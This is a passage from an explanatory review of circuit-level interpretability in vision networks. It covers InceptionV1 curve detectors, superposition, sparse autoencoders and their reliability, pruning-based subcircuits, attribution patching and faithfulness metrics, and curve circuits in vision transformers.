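This limits how far the copy can support the four claims about the curve detectors. It reproduces a preference for curves at different orientations and over a range of radii, but not the robustness to color and texture, which is much of what makes curve detection in photographs hard. Cammarata observed that shape neurons take in texture and cosmetic inputs at successive layers, which suggests where the missing robustness comes from, though the copy doesn't test this.

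### What the figure of 50,000 parameters counts

The curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters. This counts individual weights, so a 5×5 grid contributes 25, and rotated copies count separately.

The figure of 50,000 must leave out many of the weights that lead to the curve detectors. The 3×3 kernels of conv2d2 alone have 110,592 weights, because they connect 64 inputs to 192 neurons at nine positions each. The ten full curve detectors have another 64,000 multiplied-out weights from mixed3a. The figure is best read as the size of the part of the circuit that the account covers.

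Once a program has a rule for one member of a family, it can write the others by rotation, so Olah didn't have to decide each of the 50,000 weights separately. This makes the result more convincing. Someone adjusting the weights one at a time could make a network fit the drawings without having any general account of curves. A short program that applies the same rule everywhere leaves much less room for that.

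### What the copy proves

The hand-written network shows that the stated algorithm is sufficient for the behaviour the team tested. Its neurons have the arcs found in InceptionV1's weights, and it responds to drawn curves much as InceptionV1 does. Before the team built it, someone could have argued that the arcs were incidental and that the response depended on connections too small or too numerous to read.

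The hand-written copy's ability to detect curves doesn't establish that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm. A detector that compared each 91-pixel patch directly with a stored picture of an arc might respond similarly to drawn curves. We have reason to think that InceptionV1 combines tangent lines and curves because its own weights have that pattern, and the copy shows that a network with this pattern would behave in the right way. If the copy also reproduced the natural detectors' faults, such as the gaps between their orientations or the sudden changes in response to nearly identical drawings, that would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, because a designer who only wanted to detect curves would have no reason to include those faults.

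The copy also can't show that the small weights do nothing. Olah and colleagues saw no evidence of a second cause of firing in the weights, but said they didn't understand the role of many smaller ones. Suppose 6,000 of a full detector's 6,400 multiplied-out weights have a magnitude of 0.01, and a photograph activates the inputs behind half of these at strength 1. If the 3,000 active weights all have the same sign, they change the total by 30. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.5. The importance of the small weights therefore depends on whether their effects add up or cancel.

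Drawn curves are a poor test of this. A thin arc on a plain background does not activate most texture and color detectors, so their weights contribute nothing. The two networks could therefore agree on every drawing even if the small weights had a large effect on photographs. Gorton found that at least some of the early neurons that nobody had been able to interpret help represent interpretable features, which is some reason to suspect that a few of the small weights matter.

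A more demanding test is to set the small weights in InceptionV1 itself to zero and compare the detectors' responses to photographs before and after. Another is to replace the natural neurons with the hand-written ones and measure how many more photographs the network misclassifies. Later layers would then receive the copy's output on cluttered, colored images, including any small differences that the drawings didn't reveal.

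## Neurons with several meanings, and new nodes for the graph (2020 to 2025)

Each neuron in the curve circuit has one main function, which is why Olah could write rules for them. Many other neurons in InceptionV1 have several functions. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, rather than to some subtle property they share. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and in 2020 considered them a major obstacle to understanding circuits. The pose-invariant dog-head neuron isn't polysemantic, because both cases it responds to are dog heads.

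Polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous. Suppose one neuron responds to wheels and to snouts, and a later neuron responds to cars and to dogs. A positive weight between them makes sense for wheels and cars and for snouts and dogs, but it also lets wheels excite a neuron that responds to dogs. The network stores the same weight for all four pairs, so nobody can tell from the weight which pairs it is useful for. If each neuron has five meanings, there are 25 pairs. (This has nothing to do with the 25 weights of a 5×5 kernel, each of which would have the same problem.)

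Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each, or train networks without polysemantic neurons. Knowing why polysemantic neurons form would make either easier.

### Cars stored among dogs

Their main clue was a circuit for cars. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars quite cleanly. Wheels excite it at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. But in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

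The network already had a clean car detector before it mixed that detector's output with dog features, so a failure to distinguish cars from dogs can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues call this mixing superposition. They think it saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't occur together, because a later layer can still recover the dog feature.

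In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

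Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later neuron projects the activations onto that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31 and applies a ReLU. The projections before the subtraction are:

| Features present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

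If only feature 1 is present, the subtraction leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and nothing for the others. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, it leaves only feature 2, which is absent. Such mistakes are tolerable only if they are rare.

More dimensions make this much easier. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In 512 dimensions, the size of mixed4a, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, compared with 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. A single active feature therefore barely interferes with reading any other, although interference from many active features can add up.

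Superposition also raises the question of why each curve detector responds so consistently to one feature. Elhage and colleagues suggest that ReLUs favor features that line up with single neurons, as curves do, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, while a shortage of neurons pushes features to share them. They warned that it was very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks.

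If features don't have to match neurons, they need a new definition. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, and they cited curves as an example. They admitted that this is slightly circular. They rejected "any function of the input" because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature, and "anything people can understand" because a network might use a property that nobody understands yet. Under their definition, 4e:55 holds three features that would have separate neurons in a larger network.

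### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover the features of that larger network without training it. It is a small second network that learns from the first one's activations. Let $x$ be the list of activations of one layer at one position in an image. The SAE processes it in two steps:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

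The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $f$, with one entry per feature. The decoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation $f_i$. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and the expansion factor is its size divided by the number of neurons.

Without a further constraint, the SAE could copy $x$ perfectly using meaningless features. Training therefore also rewards sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. The usual loss is

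$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, makes every active feature costly. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. A top-k SAE has no penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero.

In the pentagon example, if feature 1 is present alone, $x$ is $(1, 0)$. An encoder that uses the five pentagon directions as weights and −0.31 as each bias gives $f = (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. If the decoder uses the same directions, it returns $(0.69, 0)$, and the squared error is $0.31^2$, or about 0.096. Stretching the first decoder direction to a length of about 1.45 would remove the error. But if nothing limits these lengths, an SAE can also lower the penalty without making its activations sparser, because halving every activation and doubling the length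 of every decoder direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Most designs therefore fix the lengths of the decoder directions or include them in the penalty.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Researchers don't have to specify the features in advance, so they could apply the same method to InceptionV1.

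SAE features fit the 2020 definition of a circuit because that definition already allowed directions as nodes. In the formula $n_1 W n_2^T$, the earlier feature's decoder direction can serve as $n_1$ and the later feature's encoder weights as $n_2$. The two neurons in the wheel and snout example would become four features with four separate edges. These edges are less exact than those between neurons in adjacent layers, because the original neurons' ReLUs lie between the features each edge connects. They also come from the same stored weights, so some may be interference that the network doesn't use.

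### Gorton's search for the missing curves

Gorton trained SAEs on the five early layers that contain the curve circuit. She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training photograph and trained until an SAE had processed 5 billion activations. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so she sampled positions in proportion to their activation strength. Her penalty multiplied each feature's activation by the length of its direction. Combined with the sizes of the layers and branches, her settings give these dictionaries:

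| Layer | Part covered | Neurons | Expansion factor | Features | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all | 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | all | 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | all | 192 | 4 | 768 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 | 0.0000035 |

In mixed3b, some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations where the ten neurons leave gaps. The network therefore represents at least some of the missing orientations in combinations of neurons.

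The SAEs also split several neurons into separate features. The 2020 team had tried and failed to classify neuron 44 in conv2d1. Gorton's SAE broke it down into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, color contrast and complex Gabor filters. Neuron 376 in mixed3b, which responds to object boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

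The double curve neuron 3b:359 was a good test case because superposition could easily explain its two preferred orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features: a curve detector for each orientation and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a higher L1 penalty. The maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, and those of the two single curve features rose.

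This supports her suspicion, but the result depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. With one value the graph has a substantial node for double curves, and with another it has mostly nodes for single curves. The reconstruction error can't be used to tell which version matches what later layers use. One could check whether the two curves affect later neurons differently.

Gorton published the study at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML and called it a very early report. She presented examples and thought they represented a general trend, but didn't try to show this systematically. She also didn't report how much of the activations her features fail to reconstruct.

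To save computing time, she had trained SAEs on a single branch of mixed3a and mixed3b, wrongly assuming that each feature would stay in the branch with the best kernel size for it. In a later version, she trained an SAE on all of mixed3b and found many features that seemed to be spread across branches. The features she had already reported remain valid, but an SAE trained on one branch misses features spread across several.

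### Features and branches

Gorton also used the whole-layer SAE to check branch specialization, the tendency of related features to gather in one branch. All 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch, but counting neurons could mislead if many features don't match neurons. Gorton instead measured how much of each feature's direction lies in that branch, ignoring negative coefficients. No feature was entirely in the 5×5 branch, but the most concentrated ones reached about 80%. Curve detectors were disproportionately common among these, which agrees with the neuron count.

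*Branch Specialization* offers a possible reason. Each branch has two steps, and the second receives only the first's output. If the first step happens to produce features useful for detecting curves, training is more likely to form curve detectors in the second, which in turn makes those features more useful in the first. The earliest known case arose unintentionally when AlexNet's designers split its first layers into two halves to fit them on two graphics processors. One half developed black-and-white Gabor filters, while the other developed color detectors. The same division appeared each time researchers retrained the network.

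Bozoukov looked for specialization in mixed4a through mixed4e, where superposition seems to be common. Ordinary SAEs often end up with many dead features, which almost never activate. To avoid this, he used top-k SAEs with $k = 32$ and an expansion factor of 16, and made the decoder's weights the transpose of the encoder's. For mixed4a, this gives 8,192 features, at most 32 of them active at any position. He trained each SAE on about a billion activations from the whole layer, taking the ten strongest positions in each photograph.

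To trace a circuit, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to a feature and looked for the activation vector in the next layer that changed most. He then chose the feature whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to that vector. Because he used this method instead of multiplying weights, each edge measures the effect of an intervention on particular images, unlike a 2020 edge, which is a fixed property of the network.

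The circuit he presents begins in mixed4b with features for animals facing left and right. Both lead to a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which responds more strongly to animals near the bottom of the image. The mixed4c feature leads to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. The first step looks much like the "unioning over cases" that Olah and colleagues found in the dog-head circuit.

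The circuit is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Removing a whole activation vector removes every feature active at that position, so a different feature may have caused the change in the next layer. The procedure also always returns a most similar feature, even when the similarity is low, and Bozoukov reports no comparison with randomly chosen features. He published the results in a five-page workshop paper at the computer vision conference CVPR and described them as examples of a trend, not a full classification.

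His evidence for specialization has a similar weakness. About 40% of the mixed4c feature's norm lies in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. Whether 40% is a lot depends on how the share is calculated. An evenly spread feature would have 12.5% there if the share is a sum of squared coefficients, but about 35% if it is a ratio of vector lengths, which would make 40% hardly remarkable. He also plotted the feature directions of mixed4b and mixed4c in two dimensions and found the animal features arranged in similar rings around the others. Such plots can distort distances badly, so they are at best a reason to look further.

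Other researchers have since mapped more than single chains of features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for example, builds a graph of an entire vision model from SAE features.

### What the new nodes leave out

A neuron's activation is exactly what the network computes, whatever the neuron means, while an SAE feature's activation is another model's estimate. Together, the features never exactly reproduce the original activations. The missing part still affects later layers, so a graph made only of features can't fully explain what those layers do.

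For vision models, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, measured this remainder in DINOv2, a large image model. They replaced the activations in its last layer with reconstructions from several kinds of SAE, using an expansion factor of 8, and checked how well the model could still classify images:

| Nodes | Variance explained | Accuracy | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 100% | 84.3% | 36.2 |
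| SAE with L1 penalty | 47.8% | 77.6% | 19.3 |
| Top-k SAE | 88.6% | 82.2% | 47.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 99.97% | 84.3% | 22.6 |

The coherence score measures how similar the images that most excite a node are. A JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, reconstructed the layer almost perfectly, but its features were less coherent than the original neurons. The top-k SAE improved coherence but lost about a tenth of the variance and two percentage points of accuracy. Gorton's L1 SAEs may have done much better than the one in this table, which was trained on a different network with different settings, but confirming this would require measuring them on InceptionV1.

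### Would another run find the same features?

The features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't provide a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

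Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. SAEs with an L1 penalty were far more consistent at similar sparsity, with 81% of features stable and 0.3% unstable, but they explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%).

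When Gerasimov and colleagues removed the unstable features, the reconstruction and the model's predictions suffered only slightly, even though they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones in the comparison. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of activation space. In an artificial test, 20 features that all lay in one plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while features outside it came back almost perfectly. A plane can be divided into directions in many equally good ways, and each run settles on a different one.

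Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to identify the stable features of a top-k SAE that takes less compute. Six statistics from a single run predict stability well, and the best predictor is how crowded a feature's direction is. Features with many close neighbours are more likely to reappear in another run.

These results are for language models, but they raise a doubt about the new curve features. If curve orientation occupies a small region of activation space, another training run might divide it at different angles. The number of curve features and their exact orientations would then depend partly on the seed, though the claim that InceptionV1 represents the missing orientations would still hold. Gorton used an L1 penalty, which is a reason to expect more stability than in Bozoukov's top-k SAEs. *Structuring Sparsity*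 goes further and argues that both neurons and SAE features break up a single continuous whole.

### Good scores from random directions

Neither stability nor good reconstruction is enough to show that a feature is real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the top-k design recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

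They then trained SAEs on real language models while freezing some of the SAEs' weights at random values, or letting the feature directions move only slightly from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. An SAE can therefore score well on the standard tests without having learned much about which directions the model uses.

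Gorton's curve features are better supported than this might suggest. Drawn curves test a precise prediction about each feature, whereas the automated score only measures whether a feature can be described well enough to predict when it fires. Curves are also common (3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases), and SAEs recover common features best. Her other examples rely more heavily on photographs and feature visualizations, so a comparison with a partly random SAE would be more informative for them.

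### Splitting neurons without a second model

Some researchers avoid the remainder by splitting the neurons themselves. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a polysemantic neuron with several that respond to one concept each. According to Bağcı and colleagues, this method needs labelled images and leaves an extra neuron that nobody can interpret. Their own method, DUNE, needs no labels.

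DUNE assumes that a neuron with several meanings has different inputs for each. It collects the image positions that excite the neuron most, calculates the attribution of every earlier neuron at each position, and clusters the results. For 4e:55, one would expect the cat faces to form one cluster and the car fronts another. It then gives each cluster its own copy of the neuron. If an earlier neuron matters mainly for one cluster, that cluster's copy receives its whole weight. Otherwise, the copies share the weight. The copies' weights always add up to the original weights, so their activations before the ReLU add up to the original neuron's.

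In DINOv2, the new nodes had a coherence score of 64.9, higher than any of the SAEs in the study, with no loss of accuracy. They were fairly consistent between runs on the same data, with an average similarity of about 92%. But unlike SAE features, they are often active at the same time and can take negative values, which makes them harder to interpret.

DUNE also treats each neuron separately. It can split a neuron that holds several features, but it doesn't reassemble a feature that the network has spread over several neurons. If it were applied to InceptionV1's car circuit, each dog neuron would probably gain a separate node for cars, and someone would still have to work out that these nodes are parts of one feature.

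## Circuits defined by causal effect, and curves in a vision transformer (2022 to 2025)

SAEs and DUNE supply new nodes for a circuit, but researchers still have to decide which nodes and edges belong to it. In 2020, they mostly kept the largest weights and judged whether the result made sense. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) instead tested how much of a network they could delete while one chosen feature kept responding as before, and treated what was left as that feature's circuit.

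### Pruning a network down to one feature

Hamblin and colleagues deleted kernels, the grids of weights between pairs of neurons, so every surviving kernel is an edge in the 2020 sense. Let $f(x)$ be the feature's response to image $x$ in the full network, and $\bar f(x)$ its response after pruning. For a given number of remaining kernels, the aim is to make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \left|f(x_i) - \bar f(x_i)\right|$$

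The remaining kernels keep their original weights. If they were retrained, the smaller network could learn a new way to compute the feature, and the circuit would no longer describe the original network.

There are far too many combinations of kernels to try them all, so the team gave each kernel a score. If a kernel adds $a_p$ to the later neuron's total at position $p$, its score is the average over all positions of

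$$\left|a_p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_p}\right|$$

The derivative measures how strongly the feature reacts to a small change in that contribution, so the product estimates how much the feature would change if the contribution disappeared. If one kernel contributes 3 where the derivative is 0.1, and another contributes 0.5 where the derivative is 2, their scores are 0.3 and 1, so the second kernel should be kept over the first despite its smaller contribution.

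The team tested this on 60 neurons from each of four networks (AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18 and Inception), using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Scores based on derivatives preserved the features better than the size of the weights did. Turner, Wu and Batson later found the same in a language model.

Some features needed only a small part of the network. Neuron 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 kernels, but 13 of them were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the originals. Its feature visualization looks complicated, but the strongest path through those 13 kernels mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre. Other features deteriorated after much lighter pruning. Correlation is a lenient measure because it ignores changes in overall strength, and 2,000 random photographs may include few examples of a second pattern that a feature rarely responds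 to.

### A circle detector in separate pieces

Because the scores depend on the images, one can also prune for a few images instead of a whole collection. Hamblin and colleagues call the result a subcircuit. They first used subcircuits to study a polysemantic AlexNet neuron that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Pruning for terriers removed the neuron's response to metal while leaving its response to terriers intact, and pruning for metal did the reverse. The two subcircuits used similar kernels in the first layer and different ones later. When the team split the same images into two random halves, they could not distinguish the resulting subcircuits. This supports the idea that such neurons hold separate features, since the same kernels should handle both kinds of image if they had some hidden property in common.

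The next neuron, conv4:53, is a concentric circle detector in AlexNet. The team drew 90-degree arcs of many sizes and rotations and plotted the neuron's response to each. They picked one arc that excited it strongly, pruned the network for that image, and repeated the test. In the pruned network, the neuron still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A second subcircuit, pruned for an arc at a different rotation, likewise responded to arcs of other sizes only at that arc's rotation.

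The two subcircuits had an overlap of less than 0.1 (the number of kernels in both divided by the number in either). Small subcircuits can have a low overlap by chance (about 0.03 for two random selections of 5% of the kernels), so the responses to the drawings are better evidence that the subcircuits are separate.

The result also fits the circle circuits in InceptionV1. Each member of the curve family there excites a circle detector through its own kernel, so arcs at different rotations should depend on different kernels. The circle circuits were found by reading weights, while this result came from deleting weights in a different network.

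Conv4:53 also has connections that stop it from responding to squares. Corners of every size and rotation produced negative responses, even though a right-angled corner is tangent to an arc at both ends and angles slightly excite InceptionV1's curve detectors. The team also isolated subcircuits for this inhibition, and those for different corner rotations again overlapped by less than 0.1.

### Transformers and the residual stream

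A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which for a vision transformer are square patches of the image. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 224-pixel image gives 196 of them. Each token has a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token separately. If $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of these parts in layer $i$, the stream after that layer is

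$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

In InceptionV1, information from conv2d2 reaches mixed3b only through mixed3a. In a transformer, whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so any later layer can read it directly. For example, in the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found, two neurons in the first MLP detect an opening quotation mark and its type, and an attention head in layer 10 uses their output. *Talking Heads* also found that early layers in two language models write features into small parts of the residual stream for later layers to read.

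A 12-layer transformer has 11 pairs of neighbouring layers but 66 pairs that can be connected in this way. Attention adds a further difficulty because how much one token takes from another depends on the input, so the link between two features at different tokens has no fixed weight.

One objection to *Zoom In*, raised when it appeared in 2020, was that very deep networks with residual connections seem to adjust a representation a little at each layer. This looks more like continuous reshaping than like building a curve from lines and a circle from curves. If that is right, there might be no particular layer at which a curve detector appears, and a graph of discrete features would impose steps that the network doesn't have. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in ResNetV2-50, a residual network, but they hadn't traced how that network builds them.

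### Attribution patching

Even without fixed weights, one can test how changing a feature's value affects the output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model choosing between "is" and "are" after "The teacher". They run the model on that phrase, but set one feature to the value it has for "The teachers". If this makes "are" more likely relative to "is", the feature carries information about grammatical number. The change in the output is the feature's indirect effect.

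Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, and a model can have hundreds of thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using derivatives. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applies the idea to an edge from an upstream feature $u$ to a downstream feature $d$:

$$I(u\to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u-u')$$

Here $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as the model's score for the correct class, and $u'$ is the median of $u$ over the dataset. The last factor is how far $u$ in this image is above that median. The middle factor converts this difference into a change in $d$, and the first factor converts that into a change in $m$.

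Suppose $u$ is 2 and its median is 0.5, $d$ rises by 0.6 for each unit of $u$, and $m$ rises by 1.5 for each unit of $d$. Then the edge has an estimated effect of

$$1.5 \times 0.6 \times (2-0.5) = 1.35$$

For two neurons in adjacent layers, the middle factor is the weight between them if the later neuron is active. The formula therefore extends the older attribution, an activation times a weight, by accounting for whether the later feature affects the result.

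The estimate assumes that the slopes are constant between $u'$ and $u$. Suppose instead that $d = \max(0,\,0.6u - 0.9)$. The slope at $u = 2$ is 0.6, so the estimate is still 1.35. But $d$ is 0.3 at $u = 2$ and 0 at $u = 0.5$, so the true effect is $1.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. Integrated gradients, a method that needs more computation, averages the slope at several values between $u'$ and $u$. In this example the slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the way and 0.6 for the rest, and the average of 0.2 gives the correct answer. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten intermediate values.

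### Faithfulness and completeness

Estimated effects help to find a circuit, but checking it takes an actual intervention. Let $G$ be the full graph, $C$ the circuit and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit. To compute $m(C)$, researchers run the model with every node outside $C$ fixed at a typical value, such as its mean or median over the dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

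$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(G)-m(\emptyset)}$$

If the full model gives the correct class a score of 8, the empty circuit gives 2 and the chosen circuit gives 7.1, then faithfulness is $5.1/6 = 0.85$. Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. If the rest of the model gives 2.6, completeness is $0.6/6 = 0.1$. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because little of the behaviour remains once the circuit is gone.

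Faithfulness and completeness can disagree. Suppose a model has two features that each suffice to recognise an apple, and a circuit contains only one of them. The circuit alone gets the full score, so it is perfectly faithful. But the rest of the model also gets the full score without the circuit, which shows that the circuit is incomplete and leaves out half of the mechanism.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit omits a feature that counts against the correct class, its score might be 9, which gives a faithfulness of about 1.17. The circuit then does better at the task than the model does, which makes it a worse description of the model. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* caps such values at 1, which prevents them from raising an average but hides how often they occur.

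The value that replaces missing nodes also matters. Setting them to zero, for instance, can put later layers into states that no ordinary input produces. Gao and colleagues used mean values instead, but they say that even this is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter test.

### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) avoids the need for edges between distant layers by placing its nodes in the residual stream. An early layer's output reaches a distant layer only through the stream at each layer in between, so edges between neighbouring layers are enough. A feature that the network carries forward unchanged appears as a chain of similar nodes.

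The researchers trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream after each layer of three models: a ViT trained on labelled images, DINOv2 trained on images without labels, and CLIP trained on images with captions. They chose settings that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then annotated about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer in each model, looking at both the patches and the whole images that activated each feature most. Many early features seemed meaningless until the researchers looked at single patches. For example, one feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within one patch.

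In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people outside the field rated the features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Features in the early layers mostly concerned color, lines and other simple properties, while features for objects and their parts became more common in later layers. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the narrow space between two objects.

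To find a circuit for an image, the method works backwards:

1. In the last layer, it selects the $k$ features that matter most for the predicted class.
2. In the layer before, it adds up each feature's estimated effects on the features already selected, and keeps the $k$ features with the highest totals.
3. It repeats the second step until it reaches the first layer.

Earlier methods ranked a feature by its effect through all later features, including those not selected for the circuit. Suppose feature A has an effect of 0.5 through the selected features and none through others, while B has 0.2 through the selected features and 0.9 through others. Earlier methods would rank B higher, with a total of 1.1, although most of its effect runs through features outside the circuit. The backward selection ranks A higher because it counts only the effect through selected features.

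To save computation, the researchers average each feature over all patches, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster and brings it down to a few seconds per image. They also correct the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, both the selection and the correction improved the faithfulness scores:

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
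| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, with both improvements | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, earlier method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features, with backward selection | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, with both improvements | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The score of 94.1% is the area under a curve of faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them. It doesn't mean that one small circuit explains 94.1% of the ViT's behaviour. Very large circuits are faithful almost by definition, which is partly why random features score about 30%. The circuits that the researchers draw and discuss have only three features per layer, and the score doesn't show how faithful those are.

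Completeness distinguishes good circuits from bad ones less clearly than faithfulness does. The completeness results are even better, at 99.6% or more for all three models when subtracted from 100% so that higher is better. But random circuits score between 78% and 90% on the same scale, because deleting enough features of any kind ruins a model's predictions.

Neither measure shows whether the edges are right, so the researchers added a third, called causality. They removed the circuit's nodes in one layer and measured how much the activations of its later nodes fell. The average drop was about 54% in each model, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. They also tried ranking nodes by their influence on the next layers, a method Rajaram and colleagues had developed for convolutional networks. For the ViT, this method did slightly better on causality (57.2%) but much worse on faithfulness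 (56.3%). A circuit can have strong internal connections and still leave out much of what determines the output.

Removing features from the model gives more direct evidence that the graphs identify features it uses. The ViT's circuit for a photograph of a freight car included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers found misleading features like this in seven classes and removed one for each class. The model's score for distinguishing real members of these classes from images that contained only the misleading cue then rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Each removed feature came from the circuit of a single image, so its role in the class evidently extended beyond that image.

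### Gradual change or separate steps

The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple is relevant to the 2020 objection about residual networks. Up to layer 5, its main features respond to green. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, and one for round fruit appears in layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and persists to the end.

Much of this circuit carries information forward with little change, which is consistent with the objection. For each feature, the circuit always included the next-layer feature with the most similar direction, and in most layers that feature also had the strongest edge. But some features combine earlier ones. Two features in layer 3 have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to one in layer 4, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62, so the later feature seems to draw on both.

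This makes the strongest version of the objection less plausible, since a specific feature for Granny Smith apples appears well into the network and builds on simpler ones. The evidence is weaker on whether the change from simple to specific features is gradual. A separate SAE for each layer always divides the stream into discrete features, so a direction that turned slowly from layer to layer would also appear as a chain of similar nodes.

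### Curves in a vision transformer

The same procedure can explain a single feature. Instead of the score for a class, the researchers took $m$ to be the activation of L3#801, feature 801 in layer 3 of the ViT, where the first layer is layer 0. It detects curves that form the upper half of a circle. Working backwards from it, they found these steps:

- In layer 0, several color-contrast features respond to changes of color.
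- In layer 1, these combine into a line detector, L1#299.
- In layer 2, line detectors combine into a curve detector, L2#579.
- In layer 3, curves and lines combine into the more complex curve detector, L3#801.

The steps from color contrast to line and from line to curve both have counterparts in InceptionV1, where the line-to-curve step resembles the one from mixed3a to mixed3b. The researchers found similar circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP, where lines at different angles combine into curves.

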